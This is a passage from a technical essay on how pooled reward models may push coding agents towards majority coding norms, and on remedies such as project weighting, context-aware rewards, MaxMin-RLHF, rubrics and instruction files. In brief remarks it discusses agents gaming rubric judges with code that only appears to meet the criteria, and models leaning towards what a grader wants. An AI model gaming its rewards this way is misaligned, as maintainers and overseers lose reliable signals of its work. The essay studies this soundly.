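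The rise in `snake_case` from 40.7% to 49.8% is a change in the average, which doesn't by itself show convergence. If the average share is p, the variance between projects can be at most p(1 − p). That limit rose from 0.241 to 0.250, so the projects could even have become more different from each other. In *Converging Naming Styles*, by contrast, the common patterns were already well above 50%, so any further rise lowers the limit.

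Xu and colleagues' contest experiment also suggests that convergence is most likely in new projects, where a model has no code to imitate and its own defaults have the most influence. When a model wrote Python from the problem description alone, the cosine similarity between its code and a human solution was 0.21 to 0.27, depending on the model (identical code would score 1). When the model revised that human solution, the similarity was 0.50 to 0.85. Zhu and colleagues' agents likewise kept to the style of nearby code in almost every controlled trial.

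### Which parts of the code converge?

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 Python programs published for 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so comparing programs within a contest largely controls for differences in purpose. Burtch measured similarity in wording from the words and symbols in each program, and similarity in approach with a model that places programs close together when they do similar things.

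After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the programs became more alike in wording, such as variable names and routine code for loading data or drawing charts. Burtch found no significant change in approach, and the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge.

Burtch also checked whether the programs differed in fewer independent ways, using a measure called effective rank:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

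where p_k is the share of the variation that lies along direction k. If the variation is spread equally over ten directions, the effective rank is 10, and if nearly all of it lies along one, the effective rank is close to 1. It fell for wording but not for approach.

The clearest example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers have long favored 42, after a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from roughly 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% in May 2026.

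Burtch attributes the pattern to what people ask for. They tell an assistant which algorithm to use but not which seed or variable names, so the assistant uses its defaults for those. If that is right, unstated norms, which often include error handling, are the most likely to be replaced by the assistant's defaults. A contest also gives people a reason to try different approaches, while someone who just wants a bug fixed may leave the approach to the agent as well.

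*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) is useful evidence against the claim that AI makes all code more repetitive, but it doesn't tell us whether projects are converging, because it compared functions only within each project. It covered code from 2021, 2024 and 2026 in 25 Java and 25 Python established projects, all with traces of coding agents by 2026. Functions became less similar on two of the three measures in Java and showed no significant change in Python. Code within projects can become more varied while the differences between projects shrink, as happened with the 20 projects in the worked example. The drop in similarity may also partly reflect the size of the pools. The 2021 pool was about ten times as large as the later ones, which contained only new functions, so each function in it had more chances of a close match.

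### What caused the convergence?

Neither GitHub study can show that AI caused the changes it found, let alone that a reward model did. Several other explanations are plausible, and they make different predictions:

| Possible cause | What we should see if it is responsible |
|---|---|
| Formatters and linters | Projects change when they adopt the tool, and projects without it don't |
| Shared templates | The convergence disappears when we remove files copied from templates |
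| Project age | It disappears when we compare projects at the same age |
| Larger projects | It disappears when we take the same number of names from each project |
| New programmers | People who were already publishing code keep their old style |
| Pretraining data | The model has the style before any reward training |
| A pooled reward model | Agents trained with it move towards the pool's conventions, and similar agents trained without it don't |

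Formatters mostly change layout, so they are an unlikely cause of longer names, although a linter can enforce a case pattern. Project age is a more serious concern for *Converging Naming Styles*, because the researchers studied a snapshot of each repository's code, and an old repository may have had years of changes that a new one hasn't.

The Kaggle data are better on one of these points. Burtch repeated the analysis using only people who had entered contests before ChatGPT existed, and found that their wording also became more like other contestants' wording. Wording was also more similar in contests where more programs had comments that looked machine-written. This makes it more likely that AI tools played a part, but it doesn't show which stage of the models' training produced the defaults.

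In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared working code from five models that came well before today's agents, including GPT-4, with human solutions to the same tasks. They sorted the differences into 24 types in five broad groups. All five models differed from the human code in broadly the same ways, and the models varied most from one another in formatting. Four of the five had been through pretraining but not instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from the code the models were trained on, which would make the reward model a less likely cause. However, two models can differ from human code equally often without writing like each other.

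Other evidence points to later training. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' solutions to coding problems were less varied than human ones, and concluded from its wider experiments that RLHF reduced diversity the most. Comparing a model before and after the later stages isolates their effect more cleanly. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) did this with stories, and found that instruction-tuned models wrote much less varied ones than their base models. But those stages include more than training on rewards. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of training, and found that the same method could have different effects on diversity depending on the data used before it.

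The best opportunity to measure convergence outside the laboratory would come when a company changed its style reward and little else. Researchers could then compare projects that use its agent with similar projects that use a different agent, before and after the change. They would need the company to disclose what it changed and when.

### Is convergence bad?

Programmers who move between projects read code faster if every project names and arranges things the same way. Newcomers also have fewer rules to learn, and reviewers have fewer trivial points to raise. This argument is strongest for norms where the choice hardly matters, such as letter case in function names or the format of a comment's first line. The Linux networking developers enforced their own comment style for years, and dropping it seems to have harmed no one.

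Some of the lost variety may also have been bad code. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, the models' solutions varied less than the human ones, but they were more than twice as accurate as the average human solution and used less time and memory. If 20 projects stop pasting users' text into database commands, their code becomes more alike, and that change is worth keeping.

However, readers benefit only if the change is finished. A project that has gone from 90% stops to 36% has become harder to read, because a reader can no longer guess how the next function will handle an error. The case for uniformity is therefore much stronger for new projects than for established ones, unless somebody also converts the old code. Some developers already tell their agents to put the local style of the code ahead of general style guides. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), which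 analysed the rules developers write for agents, quotes one such rule.

When projects converge on one style, readers can infer less about a project from its code. In the example, fallbacks are the norm in 80% of the projects. Before training, a newcomer who came across one fallback could be 97% sure of being in one of those projects. After training, they could be only 86% sure, which is not much better than the 80% they could assume without reading any code. This matters when a norm reflects a constraint, as with a billing program that must not invent an exchange rate, or Google's old C++ code that can't handle exceptions. Settling on one way of writing function names causes no similar loss, because readers could infer little from that choice anyway.

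People also worry that if every project adopts the same practice, nobody will find out how the alternatives would have worked. This argument applies to questions that programmers haven't settled, such as whether a very dynamic library like Django should have type annotations. The Kaggle results weaken the argument somewhat, because contestants kept trying different approaches even as their wording converged.

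People might not notice if projects lost their variety in style. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) found that designs people had delegated to AI converged on the tools' defaults, and that those people couldn't perceive the missing variety. Maintainers with a clear norm are better placed to notice, since they can see when a change breaks it. But a maintainer can see only one project at a time, and if that project never had a norm, the maintainer has nothing to compare changes with.

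The last objection is that projects with the same style fail together. Suppose there are two ways to handle errors, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a serious, unnoticed flaw. On average, 5 projects in 100 are affected, however many use each method. If all 100 use the same one, there is a 5% chance that every project is affected. With an 80/20 split, that chance falls to 0.25%, but the chance that at least some projects are affected rises from 5% to almost 10%.

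Variety therefore spreads the risk without reducing it. That is worthwhile if 100 simultaneous failures are worse than 100 separate ones, for instance because the projects depend on each other or because one attack would work on all of them. Uniformity also has an advantage, since one fix may work everywhere. The objection matters for error handling, security and the choice of libraries, but hardly at all for names.

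There is some evidence of shared failure on Kaggle, where contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest and on a hidden part at the end. Across 129 contests, Burtch found that scores dropped more at the end when the published programs were more alike. Severe drops were about twice as common in the most uniform contests, but a typical uniform contest did no worse than a typical diverse one. Uniformity varied mostly with the contests' subjects rather than over time, so AI may have had little to do with the drops.

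## Changing the reward to respect local norms

If a pooled reward model penalises minority norms, its builders can still use review feedback. They can reweight the data, show the model more of each project, change what training maximises, or remove style from the reward.

The worse of the earlier cases provides a way to compare these remedies. In that case, the 80 projects that want fallbacks also comment more and supply 95% of the pairs, so the fallback scores 2.94 points higher. If an agent initially follows the local norm 90% of the time in every project, training with a beta of 1 raises that rate to 99% in the 80 projects and lowers it to 32% in the other 20.

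### Reweighting the pairs

The simplest remedy is to multiply the penalty on each pair by a weight. If the weight is 1 divided by the number of pairs from its project, every project has the same total influence. The 95/5 split returns to 80/20, the fallback's lead drops to 1.39, and compliance in the 20 projects rises from 32% to 69%. The fallback still leads because most projects prefer it.

Weighting projects equally requires only the repository's name on each pair, but it makes the data noisier. The pool's 40,000 pairs, once weighted this way, carry about as much information as 27,000 pairs that all have the same weight. More information is lost when many projects are tiny. Among the AIDev pull requests discussed earlier, 474 of the 1,164 repositories supplied one each. Equal project weights would give those 474 pull requests 41% of the total influence, although they make up 2.4% of the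 data and each may reflect one reviewer's mood. As a compromise, a project's total weight could grow with the square root of its number of pairs, which would split the weight 90/10 in the 40,000-pair pool.

A builder could instead give each *convention* the same total weight. The split becomes 50/50, so the reward model scores both conventions equally and training leaves the agent at 90% everywhere. This requires the audit's list of conflicting edits and doesn't help with norms missing from that list. It can also protect bad practices. If 99 projects pass users' text to the database safely and one pastes it straight into the command, equal weights would make the reward model score the security hole as highly as the safe method. Only norms that passed the earlier legitimacy check should be weighted this way.

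Brodkey and colleagues mention a method that finds the weights automatically by raising the weight of whichever groups have the larger losses. In the example, the average penalty is −ln σ(d) for the 80 projects and −ln σ(−d) for the 20. The larger of the two is smallest when d = 0, so this method also leaves the reward model indifferent.

A reward model that sees only the code gives one option the same lead over the other in all 100 projects, so the best reweighting can do for both groups of projects is to make the model indifferent. Shifting the weights further, to 40/60 in favour of the stop, would raise compliance to 93% in the 20 projects but lower it to 86% in the other 80.

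### Showing the reward model the project

The reward can favour both norms only if it differs between projects. Suppose the repository context shows each project's norm and reviewers follow it 90% of the time. A reward model that uses the context perfectly scores the fallback 2.20 higher in the 80 projects whose norm favours it and 2.20 lower in the other 20. With a beta of 1, the agent's odds of following the local norm rise from 9:1 to 81:1 in every project, a probability of about 99%.

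The builder has to recover the repository as it stood at the time of each review and process longer inputs. The main risk is that the model ignores the extra text, and so again favors the majority's norms and underrates changes that follow a minority project's norms. There are signs of this outside code review. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested reward models that score solutions to reasoning problems, and found that deleting the question usually changed the scores less than deleting parts of the solution. A reward model for code might likewise score a change mostly by the change itself.

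General reward models also do poorly when the right answer depends on who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that current models fall far short of near-perfect accuracy on users' individual preferences, and concluded that specialised training matters more than model size. Size did seem to help in one family it tested, where a model with 7 billion parameters beat one with 1.8 billion by 13 to 19 points, depending on the topic.

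Combining context with equal weights for conventions does less harm if the model ignores the context, because the lead is then zero instead of 2.94. Equal weights also remove the shortcut of always preferring the fallback, though Chou and Hoang's experiments suggest that removing a shortcut can make the correct rule harder to learn. Before anyone trains an agent, the paired-style test can show whether the model learned the correct rule.

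### Adapting to a project from a few examples

A project's norms may be hard to find in its files but obvious from its past reviews. Researchers who adapt chatbots to individual users have worked on a similar problem, and several of them use the same basic design. The model learns a few base reward functions from everybody's feedback, then scores an answer for user i by

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_k w_{ik}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

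where φ_k are the shared functions and w_ik are the user's own weights. For a new user, *LoRe* (2025) keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only the weights, so it has very few numbers to learn. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) adapted a model of this type with a few dozen ranked pairs. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used 15 comparisons from each of 28 volunteers, who then preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%).

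A broader comparison is less encouraging. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each user as a small learning task. The method takes a step from shared starting weights using a tenth of the user's training data, checks the adapted model on the rest, and adjusts both the starting weights and the base functions so that the next adaptation works better. On PRISM, a set of chatbot conversations from 1,287 users after filtering, its accuracy was 65.3%. A single shared model without personalisation reached 64.4%, and none of the other personalised methods beat the shared model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 examples from each user in the training group, the method reached 69.6% and the shared model 67.8%.

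A version of the method averaged about 38% accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users. This may be mostly bad luck rather than a sign that the model gets their preferences backwards. Users had six conversations on average, and the researchers kept half for testing. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average 37% by chance. A team that ranks projects by accuracy will run into the same problem.

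Much of this would carry over to code, with projects in place of users. If the base functions include one for error handling, a project needs only a few pairs to show whether it prefers fallbacks or stops. If each label is right 90% of the time, the majority of three is right 97% of the time. Some design details matter more for code than for chatbots. In *LoRe*, for example, a user's weights can't be negative, so the model would need one base function that favours fallbacks and another that favours stops.

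The main difference from chatbots is that a given coding norm affects far fewer comparisons. A taste for short answers affects nearly every pair of chatbot answers, but if one code pair in a thousand is about error handling, 30 random pairs from a project have a 3% chance of including one. The builder therefore has to choose examples that cover the contested norms. Otherwise, the project's weights stay near the shared starting point, which leans towards the majority's norms.

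Projects with little review history could get more examples from their commits. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) have an agent attempt a repository's old issues without seeing the solutions, then compare each attempt with the change the project made. They use the comparison to guide the agent, but the two versions could also form a preference pair for a reward model. Whoever builds the reward model should first discard attempts that fail the tests, or the model will mostly learn correctness. Even then, it could learn to prefer anything that looks human-written instead of learning the project's norms.

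### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues change what the policy maximises. Their starting point is the proof, mentioned earlier, that a single reward cannot represent diverse preferences. Suppose that group u makes up a share η(u) of the people giving feedback. By that group's own reward, a policy trained on one pooled reward falls short of the best policy for the group by at least

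$$\frac{\lambda\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}$$

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, β is the usual penalty strength, and λ, L and D are constants that describe the model. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so in a pool split 80/20 the bound is four times as large for the 20 projects as for the 80. The bound also grows as β shrinks, like the harm in the earlier calculations. But it is a minimum, so it establishes that there is a shortfall but not its size.

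Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains for whichever group is doing worst:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each expected group.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that gives that person's choices the highest probability.
3. Refit each reward model on its own people, and repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.
4. While training the policy, calculate its average reward for every group, and update it to raise the lowest.

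For code, the "people" in step 2 would be projects, so the builder wouldn't need to know in advance which ones agree.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing two groups of users. A single reward model became much less accurate for the minority as soon as the groups were uneven:

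| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The policy trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the original Tulu model in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. The policy trained with a single reward from the 10:1 mix won 55.1% and 45.1%. Each rate comes from 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points, but the 15-point difference for the minority group is too large to dismiss easily.

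The method looks better on film reviews than it would on error handling, because a review can be both positive and short, but code can't both continue and stop after an error. Suppose that each group's reward model scores that group's style 2.20 higher than the other style, and that the builder computes both rewards on the same tasks, as in the paper. Before training, the agent writes code that stops 26% of the time overall, so the 20 projects whose norm is to stop are worse off. Training raises the odds of stopping in every project until half of the code stops. With a beta of 1, the agent then follows the norm 98% of the time in those 20 projects but only 62% of the time in the other 80, so the majority is now worse off.

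To avoid this, the builder can apply each group's reward only to that group's projects. The groups' aims no longer conflict, and an agent that can see which project it is working on can satisfy both. But a builder who knows which reward belongs to which project already has most of what a context-aware reward model would provide. Max-min training then only directs effort to the group where the agent does worse.

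Scores from separate reward models can't be compared directly across groups, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. If the 80 projects' model happens to score everything higher, the 20 projects will always look worse off. The scores need a common zero, such as the score of code that the project itself merged.

### Which of a thousand projects is worst served?

MaxMin-RLHF is least reliable for the small groups it is meant to protect, because each group's reward model learns only from that group's feedback. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before it came close to parity.

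Their alternative uses shared features and a small set of weights for each group, like the models that adapt to individual users. When the minority made up 1% of the film data, its average score was 0.687 under this method, compared with 0.590 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.808 under a policy trained on the true rewards. On school mathematics problems, the shared features helped when the minority's share was 10% or less, but did slightly worse than separate models at 15% and 20%. The method suits projects fairly well, because the 20 projects probably agree with the 80 about most things except errors.

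With thousands of projects, it isn't obvious how to group them. Ten norms with two options each allow 1,024 combinations, so a project may have no close match even if many others share its choice on each norm. Grouping projects separately for each norm makes more sense. If every project is its own group, each has so little data that one may look worst only by chance. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of samples that guarantees finding the worst-served group grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between it and the next worst, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many samples. However, picking the wrong one of two nearly equal groups does little harm.

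The worst-served project's norms may also be wrong. Any decent policy would earn a very low reward from the project that pastes users' text into database commands, and max-min training would then optimize only for that project's reward.

A less extreme rule than max-min seems wiser. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min as one end of a range of ways to combine rewards, so a builder can give the worst-off extra weight without giving them all the weight. Cai and colleagues' results support this. When their training focused on the hardest tenth of users in each batch, overall accuracy fell, and even the worst-served users did worse than when it focused on the hardest half.

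### Leaving style out of the reward

A builder can also avoid using a learned model to judge style. The reward then comes from tests and each project's own automatic checks, such as its compiler, linter and type checker. In the running example, this reward creates no lead in either direction, so the agent stays at 90% in all the projects.

*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) describes a reward of this kind. The reward for each of the agent's steps depends on how that step changed the errors and warnings reported by the compiler and language server. These tools are deterministic, and Zhang proves that, without discounting, a step that improves every component never gets a negative reward.

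If a reward uses automated checks, they have to be each project's own. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tests a reward based on Pylint, a Python linter whose score combines real errors with breaches of convention. If a builder ran Pylint with one configuration for every project, the reward would hold them all to the same conventions, as a pooled reward model does, except that whoever chose the settings would determine those conventions instead of the majority.

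This remedy fails where no check expresses the norm. It can protect ChromiumOS's ban on exceptions because the compiler enforces the ban. A linter is unlikely to check that an invoice program stops when an exchange rate is missing, though a maintainer could write a test for it. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* shows that automated checks can cover more of a repository's practices than linters usually do. But somebody has to write those checks, and where nobody has, the reward does not reflect the norm. The agent then follows its default, which may favour the majority for reasons that predate the reward.

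Leaving style out of the reward also discards useful feedback, because some of the complaints that METR's maintainers had about changes that passed the tests would apply in any project. A builder could keep the learned score for those complaints and delete only the pairs about contested norms. But deletion is riskier than equal weighting, which keeps the fallback's lead at zero. A model trained without pairs about error handling may still score the fallback higher because it resembles other code that reviewers liked.

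Masud and colleagues recommend using preference rewards only for secondary goals and, where possible, giving them only to code that works. This protects correctness but not a project's norms, because the preference reward still ranks the working versions.

### Rubrics written for one repository

A rubric can express norms that no automatic check covers. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, give an agent the task and a copy of the repository. It explores the code and writes a list of criteria, each with a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). The criteria fall under four headings: which files the change touches, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating and collateral damage, and how the code should behave when it runs. A language model then marks every criterion as met (1) or not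 met (0), without running the code. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where w_i is the weight of criterion i and s_i is its mark.

The researchers used these scores to pick the best of 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics and GPT-5 did the marking:

| How they chose the attempt | Issues resolved, Qwen3-32B | Issues resolved, Qwen3-Coder |
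|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| A language model's judgement of each change | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

When Sonnet wrote the rubrics from the issue without access to the repository, results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder, so the repository contributes something. Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents and marking each attempt cost 0.3 cents, or about $2,900 for 10,000 tasks with 16 attempts each.

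*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to measure how good a change is and tested it on 7,291 changes from 15 systems. When one change passed a task's tests and another failed, the rubric scored the passing one higher 82.6% of the time on average, counting ties as half. The criteria about cheating and collateral damage alone reached only 58.3%, since a change can do no damage and still not fix the bug.

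Their repeated trials suggest how noisy such a reward would be. Scoring the same change five times against one rubric gave an average standard deviation of 0.02. When the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task, a change's score moved by about 0.11 on average, so all attempts at a task should share one rubric. Individual errors can be much larger. In one Django task, four changes made the same effective edit to a setting and nothing else, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth 0.24.

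### Do the rubrics include local norms?

The rubrics in Raghavendra and colleagues' work mostly don't cover local norms. The researchers tell the agent to look at the repository's coding style, but none of the four rubric headings is about style. They also examined changes that passed the tests but got low rubric scores, and classed 46% of the failed criteria as having little use. One category of these is "Style Nit", for cosmetic issues that don't affect behaviour. By that standard, a criterion about the Linux kernel's short variable names would be a fault in the rubric.

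Some criteria come close to local norms. One criterion for Matplotlib, a Python charting library, required that a change not keep objects in memory where the project had deliberately let Python discard them. That design decision is specific to the code, and a general reward model could easily miss it.

Gerek and colleagues exclude norms more firmly. Their instructions call for criteria that any correct implementation could meet, which rules out norms about *how* to write working code, since some correct implementations break them. They also cap the weight of criteria about added tests and changelog entries at 1, even though many projects require both.

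The automatic search used to tune the instructions also tends to favour wordings that leave norms out. It tried different wordings and kept those that worked best against test results, and a rubric did best when every change that passed the tests scored exactly 1. If the rubric includes a norm worth a tenth of the points, a change that passes the tests but breaks that norm scores 0.9 instead. A builder who wants norms in the rubric has to ask for them in the instructions, and tune the instructions against maintainers' decisions instead of tests.

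The criterion also has to state the norm itself, because the judge can't see the repository. The judge can't tell from the change alone whether it "handles errors like the surrounding code", but can easily tell whether it "lets a missing exchange rate stop the program".

### A norm worth one point in ten

Suppose an agent working on the invoice program gets this rubric, and makes two attempts:

| Criterion | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
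|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the rate for the invoice's currency | 3 | Met | Met |
| Rounds to the currency's smallest unit | 2 | Met | Met |
| Leaves issued invoices unchanged | 2 | Met | Met |
| Updates the invoice preview too | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Lets a missing rate stop the program | 1 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | | **0.8** | **0.9** |

Breaking the norm can never lower the reward by more than 0.1, so attempt B scores higher because it updates the preview, even though it may bill customers at an invented exchange rate. The penalty can be even smaller. Gerek and colleagues' rubrics have a median of ten criteria, so with weights of 1 to 3, the total is between 10 and 30 points, and a one-point norm is worth between 0.03 and 0.1.

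All else equal, the norm raises compliance. A lead of 0.1 raises it from 90% to 91% with a beta of 1, and to 96% with a beta of 0.1. But if the builder simply adds the rubric to a pooled score in which the fallback leads by 1.39, the fallback still leads by 1.29, and compliance in the 20 projects rises from 69% to 71%.

A larger weight helps, but an agent can still break the norm and make up the lost reward elsewhere. The builder can prevent this by making the norm a condition, so that any change that breaks it scores zero. Mistaken norms then do more harm. RepoNorm's norms had a precision of 86%, so if a rubric used three of them as conditions and their errors were independent, there would be a 36% chance that at least one was wrong and gave good work a zero. Builders should therefore use conditions only for norms that the project states as required.

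Neither paper trained an agent on its rubric scores. Raghavendra and colleagues leave that to future work and warn that agents may learn to game the rubric. The judge only reads the change, so an agent might learn to write code that merely appears to meet the criteria. In one of Gerek and colleagues' cases, a change scored 0.943 although a malformed line prevented the code from loading. Tests should therefore stay in the reward alongside the rubric.

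### Choosing a remedy

A builder with little time should weight projects equally and take the contested norms out of the learned score, either by balancing them or by relying on each project's checks. That keeps the reward from discouraging minority norms, but it doesn't teach the agent to follow them. A context-aware or adapted reward model can teach the agent to follow them, and is worth the extra work if it passes the paired-style test. Rubrics suit projects with a few important norms that somebody can write down. Max-min training is the hardest to justify, since it needs the same knowledge of groups as the alternatives and can overcorrect.

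The table gives compliance for a beta of 1, starting from 90% everywhere. The figures for context, adaptation and max-min assume that reviewers follow their project's norm 90% of the time.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | Norm followed in the 80 / in the 20 | How it fails | Who loses when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | 99% / 32% | The majority dominates | Minority |
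| Equal weight for projects | Repository names | Noisier data | 97% / 69% | The majority still leads | Minority |
| Equal weight for conventions | A list of conflicting norms | The audit | 90% / 90% | It misses unlisted norms, or protects bad habits | Minority if unlisted; everyone if the habit is bad |
| Repository context | The repository as it was at each review | Longer inputs | 99% / 99% | The model ignores the context | Minority |
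| Adaptation from examples | A few pairs per project on each contested norm | Finding those pairs | 99% / 99% | The examples miss the norm | Minority |
| Max-min, both rewards on all tasks | Feedback that separates into groups | Several reward models | 62% / 98% | It overcorrects | Majority |
| Tests and project checks only | Working checks in each project | Running them, and writing missing ones | 90% / 90% | No check expresses the norm | Whoever disagrees with the agent's default |
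| Rubric with the norm at 1 point in 10 | Repository access and a stated norm | About 25 cents per task | 91% / 91% | The agent trades the norm for other points | Any project whose norm costs more to follow than it earns |

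## Telling agents the norms when they work

Most projects have no say in how a vendor trains its agent, but their maintainers can tell it the project's norms whenever it starts work. If the agent tends to write fallbacks, for example, they can tell it that errors should stop the program. Written instructions are the obvious remedy for omissions, and they can also counter an agent's defaults. In the open-source projects that Zhu and colleagues tested, a written rule raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120. Nobody appears to have tried such instructions on an agent that, like the later o3 checkpoints, leans towards what it believes a grader wants.

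### Instruction files

Projects usually put such rules in an instruction file at the top of the repository. One common format is AGENTS.md, an ordinary text file with no required fields. OpenAI contributed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body. According to the foundation, a large project can add more AGENTS.md files in its subfolders, and the file nearest to the code takes precedence. The other common format is CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads at the start of every session. Recent versions of Claude Code read AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md.

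These files load automatically, so an agent doesn't have to look for them as it would for a contributor guide. But loading a rule doesn't enforce it. Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook, a script that can block an action, for anything the agent must never do. It also advises keeping each file under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer files less reliably. Rules that matter only for some files can go in separate documents that load when the agent opens one of those files.

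Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks from users). Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. About three-quarters of the repositories with such files had at least one rule about code conventions or quality. However, 74.0% of the instructions gave no reason, and only about half of these repositories stated an exception anywhere. These last figures are approximate because language models did most of the classification, and they agreed with each other more than with the human reviewer.

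### A review rule for Codex

The same file can guide an AI reviewer. In July 2026, OpenAI added custom review rules to Codex. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) explains them with an example from Codex's own repository. One part of Codex sends a notification named `rawResponseItem/completed`. If it were renamed, another product, Codex Cloud, would stop receiving it because Codex Cloud listens for the old name. The change looks harmless because the code marks the notification as experimental, and the program still compiles afterwards. The rule therefore has reviewers check for breaking changes to "raw response item events (`rawResponseItem/*`), even while experimental".

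In OpenAI's main test, the reviewer found 98% of the required problems when it had the rules and 58.3% when it didn't. Srikanth doesn't report how many cases the test contained. The test also included harmless changes, because a reviewer that objected to everything would find every problem. Broad rules easily produced unnecessary objections, while small sets of rules for particular parts of the code worked better.

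A review rule can catch both overrides and omissions, because the reviewer checks the finished change regardless of why it breaks a norm. It also works on changes made by people and by other companies' agents. But if the reviewer and the agent learned the same preferences from similar feedback, they may miss the same breaches.

### How RepoNorm finds norms

Maintainers have to know their norms before they can write any of these rules. RepoNorm, the system in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, searches a repository for norms before any coding task begins.

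RepoNorm finds stated norms by scanning the project's documents, configuration files and automated workflows, and a language model suggests other places to look. A model then extracts each rule, along with the files it applies to, its condition and its exceptions. RepoNorm checks that the evidence appears in the source, and another model call checks that the evidence supports the norm's full scope. For instance, a command that appears once in a workflow isn't necessarily an obligation for the whole project.

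Unstated norms take more work:

1. RepoNorm indexes the source code, and a language model describes what small units of it do.
2. A model looks for similarities between these descriptions and proposes a norm, together with a search for all the code the norm might govern. For the earlier rule about Jinja's filters and empty lists, the search covers every function in the file of filters.
3. RepoNorm runs the search and inspects either all the results or a sample. It labels each one as support, a counterexample, irrelevant or unclear.
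4. A model examines the counterexamples and can narrow the norm once, after which RepoNorm repeats the checks.

Running the search before inspecting any results makes it harder to support a norm with a few convenient examples.

A model then does a final check on both kinds of norm. It sees the evidence but not the earlier stage's overall verdict, so the verdict can't sway it. If the current code leaves a specific question open, RepoNorm searches the Git history for relevant changes. History alone can't establish or refute a norm, so RepoNorm accepts a norm only if current evidence supports it, rejects it only if current evidence contradicts it, and otherwise marks it for review.

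RepoNorm puts the accepted norms into a package of text files, organized by the part of the repository each norm governs. An agent about to edit Jinja's filters can open the page for that file and see the norms, their exceptions and the code that supports them. The agent decides which pages to read.

### Results on 121 tasks

The researchers tested the packages on RepoNormBench, a set of 121 tasks from six Python projects. They identified 160 norms in those projects without consulting RepoNorm's packages, and wrote automatic checks for them. Their main measure is the norm compliance rate,

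$$NCR = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{P_i}{P_i+F_i}$$

where T is the number of tasks, and P_i and F_i are the numbers of norms that the agent met and broke in task i.

*Contribution* norms cover tests, documentation, changelogs, style and type annotations. *Behavioural* norms cover what the code does and how other programs use it. Each cell gives the result without the package, then with it:

| Model | Contribution norms met | Behavioural norms met | Tasks that passed all tests | Tasks that passed all tests and norm checks |
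|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% → 49.2% | 96.5% → 96.0% | 59.5% → 68.6% | 3.3% → 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% → 43.4% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 2.5% → 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% → 33.3% | 87.6% → 90.3% | 30.6% → 36.4% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

The package clearly improved compliance with contribution norms for all three models. Compliance stayed at 26% to 35% when agents got ordinary documentation generated by another system, so having more to read doesn't explain the improvement. The changes in behavioural compliance were small and could be due to chance. None of the gains in passing tests was statistically significant.

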